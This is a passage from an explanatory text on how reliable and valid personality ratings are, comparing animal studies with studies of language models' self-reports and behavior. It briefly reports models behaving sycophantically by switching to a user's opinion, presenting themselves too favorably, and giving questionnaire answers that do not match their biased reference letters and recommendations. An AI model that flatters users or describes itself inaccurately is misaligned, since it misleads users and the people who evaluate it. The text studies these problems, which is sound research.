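The right-hand column probably makes the ratings look more stable than they were. Rawlings and colleagues used ICC(3,k), apparently for the average of the two rounds. If so, the correlation between the rounds, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, is about .75 for dominance and .37 for agreeableness. Even so, dominance was the most stable trait in both studies. It is also one of the traits on which raters agree best at a single time, which alone would raise its retest correlation.

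Over the ten years, average dominance rose, while average agreeableness and reactivity fell. But the reliable change index showed a real change in dominance for only 18 percent of the animals, compared with 58 percent for reactivity. For extraversion, the figure was only 2 percent, although that trait's rank-order stability was lower than dominance's.

Only four people took part in both rounds. For four of the six traits, ratings were more stable for the 14 chimpanzees whose raters were the same both times than for the 36 whose raters had changed. This is what we would expect if some of the stability came from raters' fixed opinions. But 14 animals are too few for a precise comparison, and the highest stability figure (.82) came from the animals with new raters.

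The Gombe chimpanzees in Tanzania provide a more demanding test because the raters, the questionnaire and the language all changed between ratings. In 1973, seven researchers, including students, rated 24 of the chimpanzees by choosing between pairs of emotions. For *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, Wilson and colleagues, 2017), Tanzanian field assistants rated the same animals in 2010 on trait adjectives translated into Swahili.

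Weiss and colleagues correlated the eight dimensions from 1973 with the six from 2010. Of the 48 correlations, nine were statistically significant and larger than .40 in absolute value. For example, chimpanzees rated as gregarious in 1973 had higher extraversion scores in 2010, and those rated as timid had lower dominance scores. Conscientiousness did not match any 1973 dimension.

Nine significant correlations are more than chance would produce, since 48 unrelated pairs would give two or three. With 24 animals, a correlation has to be about .40 to be significant. Six of the nine also fit what earlier personality research would predict. Weiss and colleagues explained the other three after seeing the results, so these are weaker evidence.

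The study is better evidence that two very different groups of people saw the same differences between the chimpanzees than that chimpanzees' personalities last for nearly forty years. An animal alive in 1973 would have been at least 37 in 2010, and most Gombe chimpanzees die before 40. The field assistants must have rated many of these animals from memory, and the years they were remembering may have begun around the time of the first ratings.

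There have been many more retests of dogs, although over shorter periods. Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, combined 31 studies with an average of 21 weeks between tests and found an average correlation of .43. Adult dogs were more consistent (.51) than dogs first tested before age one (.30). Among adults, the correlation was .60 for intervals under ten weeks and .32 for intervals over 24 weeks.

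Repeating the same test gave a correlation of .49, while a different test of the same trait gave .27. This resembles the difference between old and new raters, because a dog may react consistently to one test without having the general trait. But the second test often took place somewhere else, such as the new owner's home instead of the shelter, which may explain some of the drop.

### Retests without raters

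If ratings were stable only because raters' opinions were fixed, the stability should disappear when researchers record behavior instead. Jana Uher, Jens Asendorpf and Josep Call (2008) put 20 great apes through repeated behavior tests. According to Rawlings and colleagues, differences between individuals were consistent over two weeks. A later study by Massen and colleagues found consistency in chimpanzees over three years, and another study found that differences in how chimpanzees consoled others after fights were moderately consistent over six to eight years.

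Two weeks is too short to separate a trait from a state that lasts a month, and correlations from 20 apes are imprecise. The results still make it unlikely that raters invented the stability. Fratkin and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since ratings of dogs were as consistent as codings of their behavior (.42 for both). However, about three quarters of the people rating the dogs did not own or care for them, so they had fewer settled opinions to repeat than a zookeeper would.

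Behavior can also be reliable in the short term without being stable over years. *Individual Differences in Young Rhesus Monkeys* (Stevenson-Hinde, Stillwell-Barnes and Zunz, 1980) describes how monkeys behaved when moved to an unfamiliar place at the ages of 1 and 2.5 years. The measures were reliable at each age, but none showed a significant positive correlation between the two ages. Testing the monkeys twice in the same week could therefore have wrongly suggested that they had lasting traits.

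### What repeated runs of a language model measure

Researchers can repeat a rating of a language model in several ways. The table lists them from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Retest | What changes | What a stable result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same prompt | Only the random choice of words | A fluke in one run |
| Rewording the prompt | Phrasing, or the order of the answer options | A reaction to one phrasing |
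| Opening a new session in a different setting | The task, the user or the situation | An effect of one setting |
| Lengthening the conversation | Everything the model has to respond to | A tendency that fades as the conversation goes on |
| Moving to the next version | The network itself | An accident of one version's training |

Rerunning a prompt is a weak test because each run draws from the same probabilities. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model rating how talkative it is has a 60 percent chance of answering 4 and a 40 percent chance of answering 5. Two runs will match 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A thousand runs will average about 4.4, and so will another thousand next month if the model hasn't changed.

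The spread of these answers is sampling noise. Researchers can use it to work out how many runs they need for a precise average, but not whether the tendency lasts, because nothing has happened to the model between runs. A chimpanzee eats, fights and gets older in the weeks between two ratings, so its behavior could change, whereas a model version stays the same until the company replaces it. Researchers can even make repeated ratings match almost perfectly by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the model almost always picks the most likely answer.

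In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) asked seven models to pretend to be human and gave them the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. Agreement between the two rounds was acceptable on 17 of 21 scales for Meta's Llama 3, but on only six for OpenAI's GPT-4 and five for Google's Gemini. Bodroža and colleagues conclude that the models have limited stability over time. But none of the models was updated between the rounds, so a gap of five minutes would probably have given much the same result.

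Their measure of agreement is also easy to misread. They calculated each intraclass correlation across the items of one scale within one model, so it shows whether the model gave its high answers to the same items both times. On altruism, a scale with only four items, GPT-4o's agreement was about zero because its answers hardly varied. Its average of 4.88 and spread of 0.18 imply that it answered 5 to every item in both rounds, except for a single 4.

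The reverse happened with GPT-4's conscientiousness, which had zero agreement across items but the same total score in both rounds (3.67 out of 5).

For a trait rating, it matters more whether the differences between the seven models persisted. The averages and spreads that Bodroža and colleagues published imply an intraclass correlation across models of about .84 for extraversion and .74 for agreeableness, but only .24 for negative emotionality. These estimates are very rough because there were only seven models. They suggest that the models differed consistently on some traits, even though many of their answers to single items changed.

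Other studies disagree about how stable models' answers are. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that answers to personality questionnaires were very stable across repeated runs and temperature settings, and that answers on depression and anxiety scales were the least stable. The paper compares this to people, whose symptoms are less stable than their traits. A simpler explanation may be that a model has no recent moods to report, so its answers about them are closer to guesses.

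Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. Answers remained unstable in models of all sizes, even after several attempts to steady them. Questionnaires rewritten for language models produced no steadier answers than ones written for people. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models lack the architecture for genuinely consistent behavior.

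The disagreement may arise partly because Tosato and colleagues also varied the conversation history and the character the model played. Their conclusion also goes further than questionnaires can support. A model could give unsteady answers about how cautious it is and still refuse the same requests every day. The variation also means little until we compare it with the differences between models. If scores typically move by 0.3 points from one run to the next but models differ by a full point, the models will mostly keep their order.

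Very stable answers can also be inaccurate. A model that always describes itself too favorably will give consistent answers however many times the test is repeated. In the 2026 study of narcissism and depression, 18 of the 22 models had elevated scores on a scale that detects people who present themselves too favorably.

### New wording, new settings and longer conversations

Rewording a questionnaire tests whether a score depends on its phrasing. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) worded the same questionnaire items in three ways and found that models' results depended on the wording much more than people's did.

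*CAPE* (2025) proposes a more systematic method. Researchers vary the temperature, the instructions, the phrasing of the items, and the wording and order of the options to see which changes affect the score. They also keep the model's earlier answers in the conversation as it answers new questions. This is more realistic, but it lets the model match its new answers to its old ones, as a keeper could if she had last year's form on her desk.

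Repeating a test in a new session adds little if the prompt is the same, because the model starts from the same place. Changing the setting makes the test stronger. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models' scores hardly varied over five neutral trials but shifted when the researchers placed the models in different locations and events. The shifts were limited for models used on their own, but in AutoGen, a framework that has language models work together as agents, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

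The models could still have traits despite these shifts, as long as the subjects keep the same rank order from one setting to another. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured this stability for the personal values of characters that models played, after conversations on different topics. Every model had lower stability than people do, even though the comparison favored the models. The study ranked the characters, not the models themselves.

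For a fixed model, the closest equivalent to ageing is a longer conversation. The network doesn't change, but the text it responds to does, and the opening instructions make up less and less of it. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a standard eating disorder questionnaire. Across 50 separate runs, the scores of five of the six models typically varied by only 2 to 4 percent. Yet over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, the scores of four out of five models rose. The models also consistently exaggerated how ill the patients were compared with published data, and the repeated runs alone would not have revealed this or the rise in scores.

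*Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' self-reports hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers' ratings of the characters with the most pronounced traits fell.

### Is a new version the same subject?

A chimpanzee at 30 is the same animal it was at 20 because it has the same body and what happened to it at 20 can still affect it. Some new model versions are connected to the old one in a similar way, because the company makes them by training the existing network further, so they start with everything the old version had learned. Such a version can reasonably be called the same subject at a later age, although a few weeks of training may change it more than ten years change a chimpanzee.

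In other cases, the company trains a new network from scratch. The new network may learn from much of the same text, and people with the same aims may train it, but it gets nothing directly from the old network unless the company also trains it on the old model's output. It is more like a younger sibling than the same animal at an older age. Companies often don't say which method they used.

If a new version of a model continues the old one, a low correlation between their ratings suggests that the trait did not last. If the two versions are siblings, a low correlation doesn't count against the first rating, which may have been accurate for a model that no longer exists. A high correlation between siblings would support a claim about the company, such as that its chatbots tend to be cautious.

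Bodroža and colleagues' results include four successive OpenAI models, though they did not set out to compare versions. On agreeableness, GPT-3 scored 4.29, GPT-3.5 scored 3.67, GPT-4 scored 3.58 and GPT-4o scored 4.30. The models from the three other companies all scored between 4.17 and 4.33, a narrower range. A rating of GPT-3's agreeableness would not have held for GPT-3.5, at least for its questionnaire answers. The models were pretending to be human when they answered, and one family of models can't show how common such changes are.

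A proper test would rate two successive versions from each of many companies and check whether the companies ranked in the same order both times. The sample would be small, because each company would count as one subject. With 17 companies, as in Contreras's study, researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about .63 or larger.

Stable opinions are also a problem when comparing model versions. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year will probably expect the next version to behave like the last, and may rate it accordingly. A different group of people should therefore rate each version, using transcripts that don't show its name.

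## Checking ratings against coded behavior

Keepers who all believe that large males are aggressive will agree in their ratings, and will probably still agree in ten years, even if large males bite no more often than small ones. Counting bites would reveal the mistake. If other observers find that the males rated more aggressive do bite more, the ratings must contain some information about the animals, however the keepers arrived at them.

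### How to run the comparison

The researcher first decides which behaviors should go with each trait, before she sees any results. Suppose she has ratings of 25 chimpanzees on five traits and counts of 20 behaviors, which makes 100 correlations. Even if the ratings were unrelated to behavior, about five correlations would be statistically significant, and with only 25 animals, each of those would be about .40 or larger. She could probably think of a reason for every one after seeing it. If she instead predicts beforehand that sociable animals will groom more and sit near others more, she has only two correlations to check, and the chance that either is significant by chance alone is about one in ten.

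Next, coders who don't know the ratings record the behavior. For *A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness in Humans and Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, trained observers followed one monkey at a time. They noted every kind of behavior they saw in each 15-second interval, along with the age and sex of any monkey it interacted with. In one sample they watched each monkey for four five-minute sessions a day on five days, or 400 intervals per monkey.

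The same observers then rated the monkeys on 50 items, three of which (affiliative, warm and solitary, with solitary reverse-scored) made up a sociability score. This is a reasonable way to pick out sociable and unsociable monkeys, but it would be a poor test of whether ratings are accurate, because an observer who has just recorded a monkey sitting alone in 300 of its 400 intervals will naturally rate it as solitary.

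Coders also need to agree with each other, and the usual percentage can make them look better than they are. The monkey observers had to reach at least 85 percent agreement. Suppose two coders each record grooming in 10 percent of the intervals but pick those intervals at random. They will still agree 82 percent of the time, mostly because both usually record no grooming. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

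kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a behavior this rare, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of only .17.

### Why researchers add up many observations

Epstein adds up observations because a single act has many causes. Whether a chimpanzee grooms another this morning depends on how sociable he is, but also on who is nearby, whether he has eaten and whether it is raining. Over many mornings, the other causes sometimes make grooming more likely and sometimes less, so they largely cancel out, while his sociability has the same effect every time. The total therefore measures his sociability more reliably than any one morning does.

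The Spearman-Brown formula, with sessions in place of raters, gives the gain in reliability from adding sessions. In this invented example, grooming counts from any two five-minute sessions correlate at .10. The keepers' average rating has a reliability of .66, as it would for four of King and Figueredo's raters. The trait the keepers agree on correlates at .60 with the animals' real tendency to groom.

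| Sessions per animal | Reliability of the grooming count | Expected correlation between rating and count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .15 |
| 10 | .53 | .35 |
| 20 | .69 | .40 |
| 40 | .82 | .44 |

The ratings are equally good in every row. A researcher who watched each animal for only one session would probably conclude that the ratings were nearly worthless. With five sessions, she would find a correlation of .29, about the size of Mischel's "personality coefficient".

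The sessions have to be spread out over time. Forty sessions in one afternoon would give a precise count of how a chimpanzee behaved that afternoon, but its behavior may have been unusual because, for example, it had a toothache. More sessions also won't help if the researcher has chosen the wrong behavior. If low-ranking chimpanzees groom others to stay out of trouble, even a perfect count of grooming may reflect rank more than sociability.

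Gosling and Vazire write that in the few animal studies that had checked ratings against behavior, the correlations were often above .30, even when the researchers used single specific acts. These correlations are higher than Epstein's argument would lead us to expect. But animal studies are often small, and in a small study only a large correlation is statistically significant. If significant results were easier to publish, the published correlations would be too high.

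### How unreliability limits the correlation

Errors in the ratings and errors in the counts both weaken the correlation between them:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of counts)

With reliabilities of .66 and .50, the square root of their product is .57. That is the highest correlation a researcher can expect, even if the keepers' shared view of the animals matches the animals' behavior perfectly. An observed correlation of .30 is about half that maximum, and dividing .30 by .57 gives an estimated true correlation of about .52. Psychologists call this division the correction for attenuation.

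The researcher can estimate the reliability of the counts by adding up each animal's grooming on odd and even days separately, correlating the two totals and applying the Spearman-Brown formula. For the reliability of the ratings, she should use agreement between raters, not Cronbach's alpha across items.

The corrected figure, .52, estimates how closely the trait and the behavior are related, which matters for a theory of chimpanzee personality. For a zoo that uses the actual ratings to decide which animals to house together, the observed figure of .30 is the relevant one.

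The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 40 animals, the 95 percent confidence interval around .30 runs from about 0 to .56, so the interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0 to .97. The corrected correlation also depends on the reliabilities, and would be .44 if the counts had a reliability of .70 instead of .50. Reporting only the corrected figure is reason for suspicion.

### What studies of animals have found

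Ratings are more convincing if they match behavior in settings that the raters never saw. Capitanio (1999), in *Personality Dimensions in Adult Male Rhesus Macaques*, identified four dimensions (Sociability, Confidence, Excitability and Equability) in males living in half-acre cages. He then compared the males' scores with their behavior in other settings, up to four and a half years after the assessments. He observed them in settings including the groups they were born into, individual cages, small groups and pairs, and while they watched videotapes.

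More sociable males had more friendly interactions, and more confident ones behaved more aggressively. Anyone would have predicted these links, so they are good evidence that the ratings were accurate. Males high in Equability were less aggressive and more passive. Excitable males were somewhat inconsistent in their social behavior, which Capitanio suggests may reflect overreaction to new circumstances and thwarted attempts to escape. That may be right, but this result counts for less because inconsistent behavior is much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

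Sociability was also strongly related to how many relatives a male had in the group he was born into. Capitanio takes this as a sign that upbringing matters. But a monkey with many relatives also has more companions to sit with, so friendly behavior in that group may partly reflect opportunity. This is probably less of a problem for the observations in pairs and small groups.

A behavior test can give every animal the same opportunity to show a trait. All of the black rhinoceroses in the study by Carlstead, Mellen and Kleiman (1999) faced a new object, so differences in how often each one met something strange are unlikely to explain why those rated as fearful approached more slowly. But a test usually covers few occasions, so its reliability may be low. Gosling and Vazire also cite a 1986 study of domestic cats by Feaver, Mendl and Bateson as evidence that ratings reflect real characteristics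 of the animals. The study of dogs and their owners by Gosling, Kwan and John compared personality ratings with strangers' ratings of the dogs' behavior at a dog park, not with counts of behavior.

Ratings do not always match behavior. In *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations*, a study of Japanese macaques, the ratings formed three dimensions (Dominance, Anxiety and Friendliness) and the observed behavior formed two (Sociability and Grooming). The researchers found no association between the ratings and the behavior after controlling for sex, age, rank and number of relatives.

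This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks, because the study did not fairly test all three dimensions. Neither behavioral dimension measures dominance or anxiety, so we would not expect either to match those ratings. The Dominance ratings were associated with rank, as they should be. Only Friendliness had an obvious counterpart in the coded behavior, and its failure to match is the main evidence against the ratings.

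Even that result has other possible explanations. Higher-ranking macaques had higher Friendliness ratings, and the analysis held rank constant. If high-ranking animals are friendlier partly because others seek them out, holding rank constant would remove some of the link the researchers were looking for. The raters may also have been judging something other than how much time a macaque spends with others. A powerful male who rarely attacks might seem friendly even if he usually sits alone.

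### What researchers can code in a language model's output

Some language model behavior is easy to code. A program can reliably count words, apologies or exclamation marks, and the ratings can't bias its counts. Refusals are harder to code because a model may answer half of a request or avoid answering by being vague, so researchers need written rules and at least two coders. They can also give the model a task with a fixed set of options and record which it chooses.

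Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted four such tasks from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The measure is whether it switches to the user's side.
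- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and states its confidence twice. The researchers check whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether the two statements agree.
- **Implicit bias:** The model matches names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". The score shows how one-sided its matches are.

Researchers can collect far more observations of a language model than of a chimpanzee, so counts of the model's behavior can be almost perfectly reliable. The reliability of the ratings then limits how strongly the ratings and counts can correlate. But a thousand answers to the same prompt sample only one situation, just as 40 sessions in one afternoon sample only one day, so researchers also have to vary the prompts.

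Using a language model as the coder brings back the problem of shared mistakes. If one model rates a chatbot's warmth and another codes its replies as friendly or unfriendly, both may mistake stock phrases for warmth. Their agreement would then look like a match between rating and behavior. At least one of the two measures should come from people or a simple program.

### Do a model's answers about itself match its behavior?

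Most studies of language models have compared behavior with self-reports rather than with observers' ratings. Han and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then gave them the four tasks. They ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. They then checked whether each model's trait scores predicted its behavior in the direction that human studies suggest.

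About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, nearly five times what chance alone would produce. But only 52 percent of the significant links went in the expected direction, about what a coin toss would give. So the scores may have been related to behavior, but not in the way a psychologist would read them. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance (82 percent), and with 12 models, at least one such result would occur by luck about a quarter of the time.

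Han and colleagues also told the models to act as agreeable characters. A rise of one standard deviation in the questionnaire's agreeableness score multiplied the odds that a model was playing the agreeable character by about 50, while the same rise in sycophancy hardly changed the odds. The effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent across the three ways they wrote the character prompts. The prompts changed how the models described themselves much more than how they acted, at least on this task.

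But switching sides in a moral dilemma is only one of many things an agreeable character might do, and even in people, a broad trait predicts any single act weakly. By Epstein's argument, a fair test of agreeableness would add up many kinds of behavior, such as softening criticism, helping with dull requests and forgiving rudeness.

### Asking about a specific behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) took up this objection to their own earlier work. They note that in people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates with a specific behavior above .20, while intentions correlate with the intended behavior at about .47. They therefore added questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's attitudes, the expectations of others and a sense of control lead to an intention and then to an act. A Big Five item might ask whether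 the model sees itself as cautious, while a new item might ask something like whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game.

The researchers tested 11 models on the same four tasks. They ran each model under 54 conditions, which varied its settings and the version of the questions, and correlated its answers with its behavior across those conditions. They did this once with the questions and the task in the same conversation, and once with them in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how well the behavior in the two setups matched.

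| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one and behavior in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, ratings and coded behavior correlated .40 on average for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, within the usual range for people. Big Five scores correlated with behavior on these tasks at .06 or .07 at best, and only 3 of all 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

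The .40 average leaves out implicit bias; including it lowers the average to .25. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation for implicit bias, because people who try hard not to show bias sometimes show more of it. A consistent negative correlation can still be useful for prediction, but anyone who took the models' answers at face value would have trusted them most when they were most biased.

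The separate conversations are the more important test, because a company that gives a model a questionnaire wants to know how it will behave with users who never see the questionnaire. In them, the link for sycophancy disappeared completely. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that the questions had worked as a weak instruction, since they described a policy and a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to follow it.

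The last column supports this explanation. A model's sycophancy under given settings in one kind of conversation was essentially uncorrelated with its sycophancy under the same settings in the other (−.02). By the formula for attenuation, even an accurate rating could not have predicted such differences. The honesty result is more encouraging. If we treat the consistency of the answers (.81) and of the behavior (.45) as reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect is about .60, and the observed .53 is close to that.

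Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, which stood out in the earlier study, the link fell from .72 to −.14. Having the models play 30 different characters made their answers more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link for any of the other nine.

### Comparing one model with another

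Both studies mainly compared runs of the same model, but a trait rating compares individuals. The equivalent for a chimpanzee would be checking whether he grooms more on days when his keeper rates him as more sociable. Even if he doesn't, the ratings could still be right that he is more sociable than the rest of the group. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower ones.

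Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as one individual. The models answered standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. The researchers then gave them tasks that people might ask of a chatbot, leaving out one model that did not follow the instructions well enough. For sexism, they counted gender-stereotyped words in the reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they checked whether a model recommended better-off neighborhoods to white users than to otherwise identical Black users. For moral values, they asked for advice on dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice upheld a given value.

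The questionnaire scores showed only weak positive correlations with behavior, or negative ones. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and generosity. The questionnaires did relate to each other roughly as they do in people, with sexism and racism scores correlating at .47, so a researcher who checked only those relationships might have concluded that the tests worked.

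Poor reliability is part of the problem. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28 percent of the racism items. But unreliability alone would weaken a positive correlation, not make it negative. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well a company has trained its model to handle openly prejudiced statements, and better training may not improve the letters.

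Larger models also tended to score lower on racism than smaller models from the same family, but to recommend neighborhoods less equally. Size may affect the two results separately. Larger models may be better at detecting that a question measures racism, and may also contain more information about which neighborhoods are wealthy.

The sample is too small for the results to be conclusive. It has only 16 models, from four companies, and a correlation in a sample that size has to be about .50 to be significant. Each questionnaire was also compared with only one kind of task. The results are still a good reason not to use a low sexism score as evidence that a model treats men and women alike.

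### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test falls between a questionnaire and a behavior task. It describes a realistic situation and asks the subject to choose among several responses. Employers use these tests to select staff. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, built one around police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality. HEXACO adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. A language model then generated variations on the scenarios.

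Yost and colleagues studied invented police officers, with backgrounds based partly on police memoirs. A small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, played the officers in most of the main results. They report that the characters' choices were stable across repeated runs. The trait scores also correlated with results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and EmoBench, which tests emotional intelligence. These correlations were stronger than those for scores from HEXACO-style questionnaires.

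Asking a model to choose a response to a concrete scenario is less vague than asking whether it is cautious. But the choice is still a statement about what the model would do, and a model that picks the honest option may not be honest when a user would prefer a lie. Each scenario also offers one response per trait, so a character who picks the honest response cannot also pick the agreeable one. This can make honesty and agreeableness look opposed even if they aren't, a weakness like the one Romer and Revelle found in tick-one-box records. As with other persona studies, the results describe how one model plays police officers, not how it differs from other models.

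### What a counterpart to the animal studies would look like

No study appears to have repeated Capitanio's macaque test with language models by having observers rate a set of models and then counting relevant behavior in transcripts the observers had not read. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work showing that chatbots' self-reports differ from the personality people perceive in conversation, and Contreras's study of 25 models also compared questionnaires with people's ratings. These studies judge self-reports against human ratings, but they leave open whether those ratings predict behavior.

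A study could do this by splitting each model's transcripts into two sets, with different users and tasks in each. People would rate the models from one set, and a program or separate coders would count behaviors in the other. The researcher would predict in advance that models rated more guarded refuse more ambiguous requests, and that models rated more deferential more often drop a correct answer when a user objects. Separate transcripts matter for the same reason as separate observers for the monkeys.

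The ratings would need to be much more reliable than they have been so far. Contreras's study had about 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for deference. Ratings that reliable could correlate with the behavior counts at up to .89 if the counts were almost perfectly reliable. With 50 models, the study would usually detect correlations of about .39 or larger.

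Following Capitanio, the researcher could also compare ratings with behavior in a different setting. Raters might read ordinary conversations, while the coders count what the same models do when they work on their own with files and programs. To measure caution, the coders could count how often a model asks before deleting a file. A rating from conversations might not predict this, since a model can be careful in what it tells users but careless with their files.

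## Separating one trait from another, and the trait from the method

Suppose that keepers' sociability ratings of chimpanzees correlate at .45 with how often the animals groom, and that their boldness ratings do too. The first correlation is then weaker evidence that the keepers are rating sociability accurately, because they may give high marks for everything to their favorites, and the favorites may happen to groom a lot. In that case, the sociability ratings would reflect something about the animals other than how sociable they are.

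Favoritism of this kind produces a halo. Edward Thorndike suspected one in 1920 because ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices correlated at .63, which seemed far too high for two such different qualities. But a high correlation can't prove a halo, since the two qualities may really go together. To find out, researchers have to measure at least two traits in at least two ways.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

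Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one table. They thought every score reflected both a trait and the method used to measure it. For example, a keeper's rating of an animal's boldness depends both on how bold the animal is and on how keepers fill in forms.

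Measures have convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same trait agree. They have discriminant validity if measures of different traits do not agree more than the traits themselves would explain. Here is an invented study in which keepers rate chimpanzees on sociability and boldness, and other observers code both traits from video:

| | Rated sociability | Rated boldness | Coded sociability |
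|---|---|---|---|
| Rated boldness | .60 | | |
| Coded sociability | .45 | .12 | |
| Coded boldness | .10 | .40 | .15 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

| Requirement | Correlations to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods agree about the same trait | .45 and .40 against zero | Pass, given enough animals |
| They agree more about the same trait than about different traits | .45 and .40 against .10 and .12 | Pass |
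| Two methods agree about one trait more than one method links two traits | .45 and .40 against .60 for ratings and .15 for codings | Ratings fail, codings pass |
| The traits relate to each other in the same pattern in every part of the table | None | Needs at least three traits |

About 47 animals are enough for a good chance of detecting a correlation of .40. The last requirement needs three traits because with only two, each method gives a single correlation between traits, which can't form a pattern.

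The .60 is the problem. If sociable chimpanzees really were that much bolder, the video codings should show it too, but they correlate at only .15. Low reliability could weaken the codings, so it helps to estimate how strongly the traits themselves are related. If keepers and coders make no mistakes in common, the estimate is:

correlation between the traits = √((.10 × .12) / (.45 × .40)) = .26

This works because each correlation between a rating and a coding depends on how accurate the two measures are and, when the traits differ, on how closely the traits are related. Dividing cancels the accuracies and leaves the correlation between the traits, which is .26. Perfect ratings of the two traits would also correlate at .26, so at least .34 of the observed .60 correlation between the ratings must come from something else.

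Keepers' ratings of sociability and boldness could rise together because of a halo, in which a good overall impression of an animal raises all its ratings, because keepers believe that sociable animals are bold, or because some keepers rate more generously than others. Subtracting each keeper's average from her ratings would remove the differences in generosity. To distinguish a halo from the specific belief, the researcher could also ask for ratings of a quality unrelated to either trait, such as how handsome the animal is, which a halo should raise too.

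Another, more innocent explanation is that keepers and coders mean different things by "bold". Keepers may call an animal bold because it walks up to strangers, while coders count how often it approaches new objects. Boldness towards strangers may well go with sociability, which would explain the pattern in the matrix. A third method, such as a test with an unfamiliar person, could check this.

### How often measures fail

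Campbell and Fiske thought that most research on individual differences would fail the same comparison the keepers failed. In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at .63 to .78, not far below their reliabilities of .74 to .89. But the ratings correlated with a word-association test of the same traits at only .10 to .16. The children had evidently formed a view of each classmate, but there was little sign that they had judged the four traits separately.

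Behavior tests have the same problem. In a 1937 study of animals' drives, activity in a wheel when hungry correlated at .87 with activity when thirsty, about as high as the reliability of either measure. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Some animals probably just ran more than others. So when a researcher codes both sociability and boldness from one test, the correlation between them may partly reflect the test.

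A zoo that has not coded its animals' behavior can do a weaker version of the analysis by treating each keeper as a method. Two keepers' ratings of boldness should correlate more highly than one keeper's ratings of boldness and sociability. Campbell and Fiske report that ratings in a 1937 study of halo generally failed this test. Passing it would rule out a halo effect specific to each keeper, but not a favorable impression that all the keepers share.

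### Hyenas, apes and capuchins

Gosling's 1998 study of spotted hyenas shows how much a researcher can learn from rating animals without coding their behaviour. The ratings on 44 traits formed five dimensions: Assertiveness, Excitability, Human-Directed Agreeableness (friendliness towards people), Sociability and Curiosity. Female hyenas dominate males, and high rank brings first access to food, so the observers might have been rating little except dominance.

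Assertiveness correlated at .84 with an index of dominance, while the correlations for the other four dimensions were between −.19 and .02. Females were more assertive than males (a correlation of .60 with sex), but the sexes did not differ significantly on the other dimensions. When Gosling removed the sex differences from the ratings and repeated the analysis, he found almost the same five dimensions.

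He also collected ratings of how attractive, clean and scruffy each hyena was, which makes a good test for halo. None of the five dimensions was significantly related to appearance. The largest correlation, −.34 for Excitability, was right at the significance threshold for 34 animals, so a small effect is still possible.

The .84 is weaker evidence than it looks because the index combined each hyena's rank with the observers' ratings of it as dominant or submissive. Some of the correlation is therefore between two sets of ratings by the same people. Sex is not a rating, but the observers knew which hyenas were female and may have expected them to be assertive.

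Unreliable ratings can also produce low correlations. Even when Gosling averaged all four observers' ratings of "curious", the reliability was only .05, and ratings that noisy can correlate only weakly with rank or anything else. The study gives good evidence that the observers were rating more than dominance, but it had no behavior counts, so it gives little evidence that Sociability and Curiosity would show up under another method.

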